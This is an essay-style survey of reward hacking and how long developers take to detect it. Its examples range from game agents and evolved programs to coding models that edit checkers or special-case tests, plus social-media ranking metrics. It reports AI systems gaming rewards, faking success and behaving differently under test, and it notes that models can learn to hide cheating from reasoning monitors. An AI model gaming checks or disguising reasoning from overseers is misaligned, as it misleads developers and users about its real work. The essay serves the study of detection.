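# How long it takes developers to notice reward exploitation in trained systems

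## What reward exploitation is and how the delay before it is noticed is measured

Reward exploitation happens when an AI system scores well on the measure its developers use to train or test it, but in a way they did not intend. Researchers more often call it reward hacking or specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, an overview from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples by then. Some exploits have been noticed within days and others only after years. The delay matters because training keeps strengthening an unnoticed exploit, and the developer may release the system before finding it. Measuring the delay requires deciding what counts as an exploit and what counts as noticing it.

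### How training by reward works

A language model first learns to predict text, and then usually to imitate good answers. Reward exploitation mostly arises in a later stage called reinforcement learning, where the model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company repeatedly prompts the model, rates its responses, and adjusts it so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

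For longer tasks, developers build training environments, which combine a task, the tools the model may use and the rule that scores the result. An example is a folder of broken code, a terminal and a set of tests. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, including all the model's reasoning and actions. Many models write out their reasoning before or while they act, in text called the chain of thought. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded more than 19.3 million rollouts over 325 training runs on small models, or roughly 59,000 per run. Nobody reads that many, so developers use monitors, programs (often other language models) that read rollouts and flag suspect ones.

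The scoring rule can be a short program that checks an answer, or another model that judges it. Either way, the score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives examples such as user ratings for helpful conversation and passing tests for working code. Proxies tend to look fine at first. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that tracks the true goal across the ordinary behaviour of some starting system, and shows that this link can break once training optimises the proxy. So a developer can check a scoring rule before training, find it sensible, and still get an exploit later.

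### Why the score gives no warning

Suppose a developer trains a coding model on tasks that each come with five tests, which the model can read. The reward is 1 if all five tests pass and 0 otherwise. One task asks for a function that calculates the postage on a parcel from its weight and destination. An honest solution implements the price rules. But the model can also special-case the tests, which means writing a function that recognizes the five parcels in the tests and returns their expected prices. This function earns the full reward but can't calculate the postage on any other parcel.

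Now suppose the price rules are fiddly and the model makes 16 attempts. One implements the rules correctly, two special-case the tests, and thirteen fail. The three that pass earn a reward of 1, and the update makes all three more likely. Special-casing is therefore reinforced about twice as much as correct implementation. It will probably appear more often in the next batch, where the same thing happens again.

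The developer's main graph shows the share of attempts that pass, across all tasks:

$$\text{pass rate} = \text{honest passes} + \text{special-cased passes}$$

At the start the sum might be 50% + 0% = 50%, and some weeks later 38% + 55% = 93%. On a graph this looks like an excellent training run, but the model has become somewhat worse at writing code. To see the problem, the developer would have to plot the two terms separately, but usually only the sum is available.

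Experiments that have both numbers show this pattern. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and let them edit the file that checks their answers. The team used a separate, exact check of the mathematics only to observe the models, not to train them. When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The team then had models imitate about 15,600 worked solutions before reinforcement learning, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Several models that had not cheated before now began to do so within 100 training steps, and two peaked at cheating on 80 to 90% of attempts. Some stopped improving at the puzzles, and others switched from correct solutions to cheating.

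*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested finished coding agents on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Each task had visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combined those features as a real user would. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden ones varied widely. Among the worst runs (the 90th percentile), the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. Part of the gap is probably due to incompetence, since weaker models had larger gaps and features that work alone but clash with each other also fail the hidden tests. A developer who saw only the visible score could not distinguish exploitation from incompetence, or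 tell that anything was wrong.

The delay is harder still to measure when a model judges outputs such as creative writing. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the true quality of such outputs is usually unobservable, so developers cannot plot it alongside the reward. Exploitation then often becomes visible only after training has gone wrong.

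### What counts as reward exploitation

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the reward that a way of behaving $\pi$ earns on average under the proxy, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for what it earns under the real goal. The proxy is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

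$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score but makes the outcome worse. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house where three rooms matter equally but only the attic earns reward. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although it leaves two rooms clean instead of one. They proved that if every possible behaviour is allowed, including randomised ones, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all behaviours as the true goal does or if one of the two rewards is constant. So nearly every proxy is open to exploitation in principle. The theorem does not show whether or when a particular training run will find the exploit, so answering that requires records of actual systems.

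An ordinary bug tends to make some number worse, while reward exploitation leaves the main numbers healthy or improves them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), an account of a strange verbal habit in the company's models, draws this contrast with most model bugs, which appear as a falling test result or a jump in a training metric and lead back to a specific change.

A mistake in the reward code can produce equally odd results, but it differs from reward exploitation because the model is optimising a score that nobody chose. During the work for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards whatever the human raters liked least. The raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers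 were asleep and found out when the run had finished. The same paper contains a better example of reward exploitation. The raters had instructions to penalise inaccurate summaries, but none to penalise copying, and the model ended up copying whole sentences from the source text. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones. The code worked as designed, and the weakness was in the proxy.

People also game measures, and did so long before machine learning. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. In reward exploitation, the trained system's behaviour drifts towards the measure. The two can occur together on social media, where a publisher may write angrier headlines because the ranking system favours them, while the ranking system has learned to promote whatever gets clicks.

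The meaning of "reward hacking" is also disputed. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a March 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people use the term for two things: behaviour that a flawed training reward has reinforced, and cheating on a task that someone sets in the prompt. Either can happen without the other. A chatbot can learn flattery from its training reward without any task to cheat on, and a coding agent can overwrite a user's tests when no reward is at stake. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives no reward for scores on its tests but takes cheating on them as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, according to a footnote quoted by a commenter on the essay. The essay's author replies that this is one plausible cause among several. For instance, training on documents that merely discuss reward hacking can also induce it.

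"Reward exploitation", as defined above, covers both meanings. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, similarly includes flaws in both training and evaluation signals. Whether an exploit occurs in training or evaluation affects how it can be dated. An exploit in training begins at some training step, which the developer may be able to look up. When a model cheats on an outsider's test, the only date available is often that of the test, and the tendency may be much older.

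### The four dates

Onset is the earliest date on which the exploit demonstrably occurred in the system. The first signal is the earliest date on which a person or tool at the developer recorded a sign of it. Recognition is the date on which the developer understood what was happening and accepted that it needed action. The remedy is the date on which a change meant to stop the exploit took effect. For the postage model, the history might look like this:

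| Date | Event | Name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 March | The model special-cases tests for the first time, as a later search of stored rollouts shows | Onset |
| 12 March | Half of all rollouts now special-case the tests | |
| 19 March | An engineer skims some rollouts, sees a function full of oddly exact prices and mentions it in a chat channel; nobody follows up | First signal |
| 2 April | The developer releases the model | |
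| 9 April | A customer complains on a public forum that the model's code fails on real parcels | |
| 14 April | The training team reruns the tasks with fresh tests, sees the pass rate drop from 93% to 38% and decides to act | Recognition |
| 21 April | A version trained with hidden tests replaces the old one | Remedy |

The detection delay runs from onset to recognition. Here it is 40 days, made up of 14 days until the first signal and 26 more until the team understood it. The remedy took another week, which does not count towards the delay. The two parts are worth separating because a better monitor might have shortened the first but would have done little to shorten the second, when the evidence was already in a chat channel.

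The date of onset depends on how much cheating is required to count. Deng and colleagues use the first training step where at least half of the rollouts contain cheating. By that rule the postage exploit began on 12 March and the delay shrinks to 33 days. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) sets the threshold at a quarter and reports that a model can show little cheating when it is only about 20 steps from crossing it. Wang and colleagues tried twelve combinations of thresholds on each of their runs and reported the most common onset step with the full range. For a model that learned to exploit a judge's bias toward a certain layout, the range ran from step 301 to step 443; in their other runs it spanned under 50 steps. These are laboratory experiments with complete logs, whereas published accounts from companies are vaguer, and often the best available estimate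 of onset is the release date of the first model in which anyone saw the behaviour.

The date of noticing is also ambiguous, because different people notice at different times. In the example, an engineer noticed after 14 days, a customer after 35 and the responsible team after 40. The team's recognition is the most useful end point because the team can change the training. Recording the first signal separately preserves the earlier sighting. A user's complaint counts as a first signal only when someone at the developer notices it. Accounts of a 2026 incident at OpenAI differ in the same way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw signs in late May and that on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert on June 27, whereas Rogero describes the company as unaware until a system crash in early July.

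### How exploits come to light

The documented cases involve quite different routes to discovery, and some involve more than one:

- Someone watches the system at work. This is enough when the exploit is plain to see, as with a simulated boat that circles to collect points instead of finishing its race.
- Users complain or post examples.
- The developer's own staff notice something odd while they use the model or read its output.
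- A planned test catches it, such as the hidden tests in SpecBench.
- A monitor flags it. Monitors that read the chain of thought can help a lot, but Rogero warns that if developers build the monitor's verdict into the reward, models can learn to disguise their reasoning and go on cheating.
- Researchers study the model's internals, meaning the numerical activity inside the network as opposed to the text it produces.
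- Outside researchers find it after release. The company Sakana AI published an agent that was supposed to speed up code for graphics chips, and *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* recounts how independent researchers discovered that one of its programs simply reused memory in which the correct answer was already stored.
- Something else breaks, and the search for the cause leads back to the exploit.
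- Someone finds it by chance while looking for something else.

Measuring a delay requires dates, so each case in the following sections has either a dated account from the developer or an investigator with close access, or outside events that bound its dates, such as a product launch before which no user could have encountered the exploit. This selection favours exploits that developers found and were willing to describe. It leaves out exploits that nobody has noticed yet, which probably makes the typical delay look shorter than it is, and the later comparison of delays has to allow for this statistically.

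## Games, simulations and early text training: exploits found by watching

The best-known early exploits come from small research projects, and the published accounts contain very few dates. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers usually treated the exploit as an obstacle, fixed the bug and later told the story to colleagues, so they had little reason to record the date. Often the length of the training run is the only upper bound on the delay, and how tight that bound is depends on when someone looked at the result.

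### The boat that circled a lagoon

In 2016 OpenAI was building Universe, software that lets an AI agent play ordinary computer games by reading the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The agent needed a reward, but each game stores its score differently in memory. The release announcement, *Universe* (2016), describes a small neural network that read the score off the screen instead.

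One of the games was CoastRunners, a boat race in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for moving forward. The developers assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

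The agent's score would look like excellent racing in a table of benchmark results, but its behavior was obviously wrong on the screen. Universe let developers watch the agent's desktop during training, or save the session and replay it later. OpenAI did not record who first looked or when, but everything odd it described would be visible to someone watching.

OpenAI published its post about the boat on 21 December 2016 and wrote that it had "recently" begun using Universe for experiments. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the post, told game developers in *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games* that the company had spent "the past few months" building the software. The agent can't have played before the software existed, so the delay was at most a few months. It was probably much shorter, since Clark put training at several hours per game. The announcement of 5 December mentions success on several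 racing games but no circling boat. OpenAI may have discovered the circling in the 16 days between the two posts, or it may have saved the story for a post of its own.

The boat is still a teaching example, for instance in Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), but retellings don't help with the dates and can change the facts. For example, DeepMind (2020) described the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that developers add to guide an agent towards the goal, whereas in OpenAI's own account they were the game's normal score.

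### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Charles Ofria directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, where researchers ran software called Avida. In Avida, short computer programs called digital organisms copy themselves with occasional random errors, and those that copy themselves fastest take over the population. Avida runs an organism faster if it performs certain tasks on the numbers it receives, so that organism also replicates faster. Replication takes the place of the reward used in other systems.

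Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand a high rate of mutation. Ordinary improvements in replication speed would have confused the results, so he built a filter to remove them:

1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment.
2. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system eliminated it.
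3. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

With every improvement eliminated, replication rates should have stayed flat. They did at first, and then they started to rise.

The test was flawed because it gave every mutant the same input numbers, while the numbers in the normal environment varied. If an organism is good at the tasks but happens to stop replicating when it receives the test numbers, it appears unable to replicate, so the system keeps it. Back in the population, it receives other numbers, performs the tasks and outbreeds its neighbours. The system eliminates an equally fast organism that replicates normally in the test. The filter therefore removed the improvements it could measure and kept organisms that behaved differently under test. This required only mutation and selection, not foresight by the organisms.

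Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms began performing the tasks at random, only some of the time. One that performed a task half of the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and because the system tested only new mutants, it had to pass only once. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He instead tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

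The replication rate in the main population revealed the exploit. Ofria firmly expected it not to rise, so any rise meant that something was wrong. A coding model's pass rate, by contrast, is supposed to go up. The organisms also gained nothing by slowing down in the main population, where slower organisms leave fewer copies.

Lehman and colleagues give no dates. An earlier account in Discover (2005) places the experiment "not long ago" as of May 2005 and adds that it "took a while" for Ofria to realise what had happened. Zimmer (2005), in *Aliens Invade East Lansing*, reports that Avida can run a hundred thousand generations in hours, so the exploit probably showed up in the replication rates within hours or days. Explaining the odd rates seems to have taken longer, but nobody has published how long. Avida can record every mutation in every organism, so Ofria could in principle have determined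 precisely when the exploit began.

### A score forty times the record

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a simple evolutionary method to train neural networks to play it, with the game score as the reward. Each round, the method made 798 randomly altered copies of the current network and had each one play the game. It then averaged the 50 highest scorers into the next network, giving the better ones more weight.

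The method found two exploits. In one, the agent stood at the edge of the platform until an enemy came close, then jumped off, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy earned it a new one, and it kept repeating the cycle. In the other, the agent finished the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game did not move on to the second level. The previous record for an AI system was around 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues.

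The Freiburg team describes both exploits under visual inspection, but the second would also have been noticeable from the scores. Over 30 test plays, the network that used it averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050. The exploit worked in only 8 of those plays, and 8 scores near a million mixed with 22 very low ones produce almost exactly these figures. A spread that large would have led anyone who saw it to check what happened in the high-scoring games.

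This case has the best information on when an exploit began. Each run lasted 10 hours on 400 processors, and the team saved a copy of the network after two hours or a billion frames of play, whichever came first. None of the three copies averaged more than 8,000 points, and each scored the same in all 30 test plays, so the blinking-platform exploit was not yet established. It must have taken hold in the remaining eight hours or so. It is not known when someone then watched the agent play. The team published in February 2018 and compared its method with one from 2017, so the exploit went unnoticed for at most a little over a year. A delay of days seems far more likely, since the team had to look at the results to write the paper.

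The concept of recognition does not quite fit this case. Chrabaszcz and colleagues understood that the agent was exploiting a bug, though they did not know what caused it. They still presented the score as a point in favour of their method. Nobody was going to use the agent, so there was nothing to fix. The date on which they understood the behaviour therefore has to serve as the date of recognition.

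The bug was much older than the exploit. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that no human player is thought to have found it. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that the behaviour didn't look right, but doubted the arcade version would do the same. A scoring rule can evidently contain a flaw for decades before anything exploits it, and the detection delay doesn't include those decades.

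### The reversed reward

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a different kind of case, in which a language model learned to write sexually explicit text while its developers slept. The fault was a reversed sign in the reward code, not a weak proxy.

Such a mistake would usually produce gibberish. But training also included a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language, and the same bug also flipped the sign of that penalty. As a result, the model learned to produce the worst-rated content in fluent English.

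The case is useful for measuring delay because the behaviour was so blatant that anyone at OpenAI who read a few samples would have known at once that the run had gone wrong. Almost all of the delay was therefore time spent waiting for someone to look. The model picked up the behaviour quickly and nobody looked until the end, so the delay was close to the full length of the run, presumably some hours. A subtler exploit would hardly have been noticed sooner under the same routine.

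The raters, freelancers working through Scale AI, apparently saw the text during the night. They were marking it down but had no way to raise an alarm. The researchers later suggested giving raters an equivalent of the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, so that any of them could stop a training run.

### Run length as a limit on the delay

Most papers on such exploits give neither the date of onset nor the date of discovery. If the length of the run is known, the delay still has a partial limit:

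$$\text{delay} = (t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{onset}}) + (t_{\text{recognition}} - t_{\text{end}}) \le L + (t_{\text{recognition}} - t_{\text{end}})$$

Here $L$ is the length of the run and $t_{\text{end}}$ is when it finished. The first part can't exceed $L$, because the exploit has to begin during the run. The second part is the time from $t_{\text{end}}$ until someone examined the result and understood it. If that happened before the run ended, the second part is negative and the delay is shorter than $L$. If it happened later, run length alone does not limit the delay, so publication dates are needed too.

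| Case | Length of one run | Latest possible recognition | Limit on the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoastRunners | Several hours (typical for Universe) | 21 December 2016 | A few months |
| Ofria's organisms | Hours (typical for Avida) | May 2005 | No firm limit |
| Q\*bert | 10 hours | February 2018 | A little over a year |
| Reversed reward | Roughly a night | End of the run | One run |

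The last row is the only one where the record alone sets a tight limit on the delay. For CoastRunners and Q\*bert, a delay of hours or days is an inference from how the work was done. I think it's a fairly safe inference, because someone usually opens the results when a run of a few hours ends, and a game's results include a picture.

The people who built these systems also watched them and could change the reward the same day. They had released nothing, so they did not depend on user complaints to learn that something was wrong.

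### Whether the anecdotes favour exploits that were easy to see

These cases may not be representative, because they became famous for being funny and easy to show. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection, so dull exploits were less likely to be included.

Many of the anecdotes in the collection describe how the exploit was discovered, which allows a partial check. Some researchers did find exploits just by watching. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and some of them improved their scores nearly tenfold. When he looked at them, he saw that they were tall poles with a heavy head, and that they toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

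In other cases there was little to see, and unexpectedly good results raised suspicion. In 1997, Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected slow progress but got nearly perfect solutions almost immediately. After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he suspected the simulator. Very large braking forces overflowed its number format and registered as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. In an experiment on automatic program repair, one candidate program deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which the scoring rule gave full marks to it and all the other candidates. The sudden run of perfect scores prompted the researchers to inspect the programs, which were still broken.

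So researchers also found exploits that they could not see on a screen, but Feldt and the program-repair team both had scores that were too good to believe. An exploit that raises the score by a plausible amount and produces ordinary-looking behaviour would probably be missing from the collection, and developers could take much longer to notice it.

The copied summaries from the 2019 language model experiments were an exploit of that less obvious kind. On news articles, the copying rate reached 98%, and raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons. The researchers found that preference worrying and measured the copying, but they conceded that they had "failed to detect and penalize this behavior" while collecting the ratings. They also reported that drops in rating quality often went unnoticed until after a run had finished, sometimes well after. The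 explicit text came from the same team using much the same methods, but a single sample was enough to expose it, whereas a reader could recognise the copying only by comparing a summary with its source. Modern coding exploits are buried in long rollouts, and finding them usually takes at least that much work.

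## Facebook and YouTube: ranking targets that stood for years

Facebook and YouTube ran their ranking systems for billions of users, unlike the small teams behind the games and simulations, and the measures those systems maximised were also business targets. Facebook staff suspected a flaw in one of these measures soon after its introduction in 2017, but the company did not remove the worst part until September 2020. Much of that delay came after staff had seen the evidence.

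### How a ranking system orders a feed

When someone opens Facebook, software gives each candidate post a score and puts the highest scores at the top. Models trained on past behaviour predict how likely this user is to like the post, comment on it, reshare it and so on. Employees decide how much each action counts. In simplified form:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted chance that the user takes action $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight employees have given that action. A video site can use predicted viewing time in place of $p_k$. Real systems are more complicated. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation of internal documents, reports that Facebook's software could use more than 10,000 signals to make its predictions.

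The weighted sum is the proxy, and sorting by it automatically favours any post that raises it.

Suppose the software must rank two posts for one user. One is a neighbour's photo of a new puppy, with a predicted 30% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a "love" reaction. The other is an article about a steep rise in parking charges, with a predicted 10% chance of a like and an 8% chance of an "angry" reaction. These predictions are invented, and the example ignores comments and reshares, but the weights are those Merrill and Oremus report. A like always counts as 1.

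| Period | Weight of "love" | Weight of "angry" | Photo's score | Article's score | Top post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Article |
| 2018, after a first cut | 4 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.42 | Article |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | Photo |
| From September 2020 | 2 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.10 | Photo |

In 2017 the article scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.08 × 5 = 0.50, and four fifths of that comes from the chance that it will make the user angry. Cutting the reaction weight from five to four doesn't change the order. If all reactions have the same weight, the photo overtakes the article only when that weight drops below about 3.3.

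### Facebook's reaction weights and the 2018 change

Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button in 2016. By 2017, people were posting and talking to each other less on the site, and the company hoped the new buttons would help reverse this. It made each reaction worth five likes, reasoning that choosing an emoji took an extra step and showed a stronger feeling. One employee warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague answered that it was possible. The warning was a prediction, so it doesn't quite count as a first signal.

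The angry button was also ambiguous. In a public reply, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, once encouraged users to click it on things they disliked, even though Facebook would then show them more of the same.

In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced a much larger change. Facebook would prioritise interaction between friends and family, and it called the new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, internally. Zuckerberg said the change would be good for users' well-being and expected them to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report that also drew on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

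Under the new point system, a like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Facebook cut the reaction weight from five to four in the same year.

The change looked like a success in tests that Facebook ran in August 2018. Time on the site had fallen, as expected, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Other evidence was less encouraging:

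- In summer 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse.
- That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained by email to a senior Facebook official. A BuzzFeed post about the supposed failings of white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its posts about animals and self-care had trouble getting through. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, so Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, but he was also describing content that made his own company successful on Facebook.
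- In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported on what political parties had told them. One party's social media team in Poland estimated that it had gone from half negative posts to 80%, explicitly because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.
- Also in 2019, data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

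By mid-2019, the data scientists understood the problem fairly well. In April, Facebook had introduced a mechanism to demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, although the documents don't make clear where the company used it. A proposal to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like, or to zero, began to circulate in July. Facebook rejected a worldwide change at the last minute, and a staffer later wrote that the "voice of caution" had won. The idea came up again later that year and failed again.

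As a safeguard, Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software judged to be bad, which was usually enough to push it far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, and those stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

The data scientists also looked at a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this part reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook weakened it for civic and health posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such fixes, proposed going further. Hagey and Horwitz quote her April 2020 memo on Zuckerberg's response: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material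 tradeoff with MSI impact." This condition is a problem for detection because a company that requires corrections to preserve the score will tend to reject the ones that remove an exploit.

Facebook lowered the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes in 2020, after further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. In September it reduced "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Merrill and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their level of activity did not change. The extra weight on anger had apparently not increased activity, which was the company's own measure.

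The public learned most of this in September and October 2021. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to track this down. Both points are reasonable, but they don't contradict the data scientists' internal findings. The ranking could have favoured certain posts, as the data scientists argued, even if it had little effect on national politics.

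Evidence from later trials does not change these dates. Good Morning America (2026) reported that a lawyer questioning Zuckerberg in Los Angeles that February presented a 2016 email about increasing time spent on the company's apps by 12% over three years. Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company had set such goals and said "we changed that", which fits the 2018 change of target.

In a 2025 ruling on the US government's monopoly case against Facebook's parent company, Meta, the court found that negative consumer surveys mostly reflected the tone of media coverage and were poor evidence about the quality of the apps (Congressional Research Service, *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*). The same could be true of the user surveys from summer 2018. However, the complaints from BuzzFeed and the political parties described specific changes in what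 they published, which bad press can't easily explain.

### YouTube's changes of target

YouTube changed its measure earlier and with less apparent resistance. It began building its recommendation system in 2008 and at first ranked videos by popularity. Before 2012, the system chose related and recommended videos by how many clicks they received. In a September 2021 history of the system, YouTube wrote that it had learned in 2011 that clicking on a video doesn't mean watching it. If someone looking for Wimbledon highlights clicked on a promising thumbnail and found a fan talking about the match in a bedroom, the click still counted in the video's favour.

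In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (March 2012), YouTube announced that time watched would become the leading indicator. Views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube accepted the drop because it thought viewers were getting more value, whereas Facebook later hesitated to accept any material loss in meaningful social interactions (MSI). However, YouTube's total viewing time rose, so one of its success measures improved as another declined.

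Creators started adapting to the new measure within months. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of them, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. In August 2012, YouTube told both groups that neither trick would reliably work, because YouTube was optimising for the length of the whole viewing session. It also admitted that the old system had rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks, such as those with revealing thumbnails.

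Watch time was also a flawed target, because a person can stay up late watching random videos and regret it the next day. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer such surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict everyone else's answers and held back some real responses to check the predictions. The company hasn't given a clear date for this change, but in January 2019 it said it had made the change "a few years ago" in response to viewers' frustration with clickbait.

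Surveys are also a proxy, as YouTube acknowledges in its own history, because someone might be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. In January 2019 the company began to limit recommendations of what it called borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so, such as videos promoting false miracle cures. It started in the United States and expected the change to affect less than 1% of videos. MediaPost's *YouTube Tries To Reduce Spread of 'Borderline Content,' Misinformation* (2019) notes that the decision followed reporting by BuzzFeed News and The Atlantic on how recommendations led from ordinary clips to fringe material. By December, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019), the company had made more than 30 changes. It later reported a 70% drop in the time US viewers spent watching borderline videos that it had recommended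 from channels they did not subscribe to.

It isn't clear that borderline content exploited watch time. YouTube says that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than others, and that it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. An average can hide a strong effect on a few viewers, but the case for an exploit is weaker here than for clicks, where YouTube itself described the fault.

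Trials in 2026 made public older internal documents about a related worry, that people were watching too much. Dinzeo reports in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (2026) that YouTube set a goal in 2013 of reaching a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Tech Oversight's *YouTube* (2026), a campaign group's selection of court exhibits, quotes a 2018 document estimating that 32 million users aged 13 to 24 habitually watched for more than two hours a day. A 2019 strategy paper described more frequent daily use as "not well aligned" with the company's work on digital wellbeing.

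These documents provide internal evidence from 2018 that more viewing was not always good for viewers, though they don't change the dates of the ranking changes. An often-quoted 2012 message about "viewer addiction" is much weaker evidence. Creator Handbook's *Leaked YouTube docs reveal internal talk of viewer addiction* reports that a YouTube executive said the message concerned a separate app for making videos. Cristos Goodrow, the vice president who wrote the 2021 history, also disputed the broader accusation. He testified that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time" and pointed to its viewing timers and break reminders, according to Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026). A jury found Meta and Google liable in March 2026, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta, Google and others lawsuits re minors social media addiction*.

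The known dates for the four measures are:

| Measure | In use from | First dated internal signal | First substantial correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook's reaction weights | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Facebook's MSI ranking | January 2018 | Summer 2018 | Spring 2020, for civic and health posts |
| YouTube's clicks | 2008 at the earliest | 2011 | March 2012 |
| YouTube's watch time | March 2012 | 2015, for tabloid content | 2015, for tabloid content |

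A measure's launch is only the earliest date exploitation could have begun, because publishers may take months to adapt and a harmful kind of content may not exist yet. The date of recognition is also debatable. Facebook's data scientists understood the problem with the reaction weights in 2019, but the company as a whole did not accept that it had to act until 2020. Nobody has published the month in 2017 when the weight took effect, so the delay until September 2020 could be anywhere from two years and nine months to three years and eight months. Counting only to 2019 would shorten it to roughly two years.

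### Whether the software or the publishers exploited the measure

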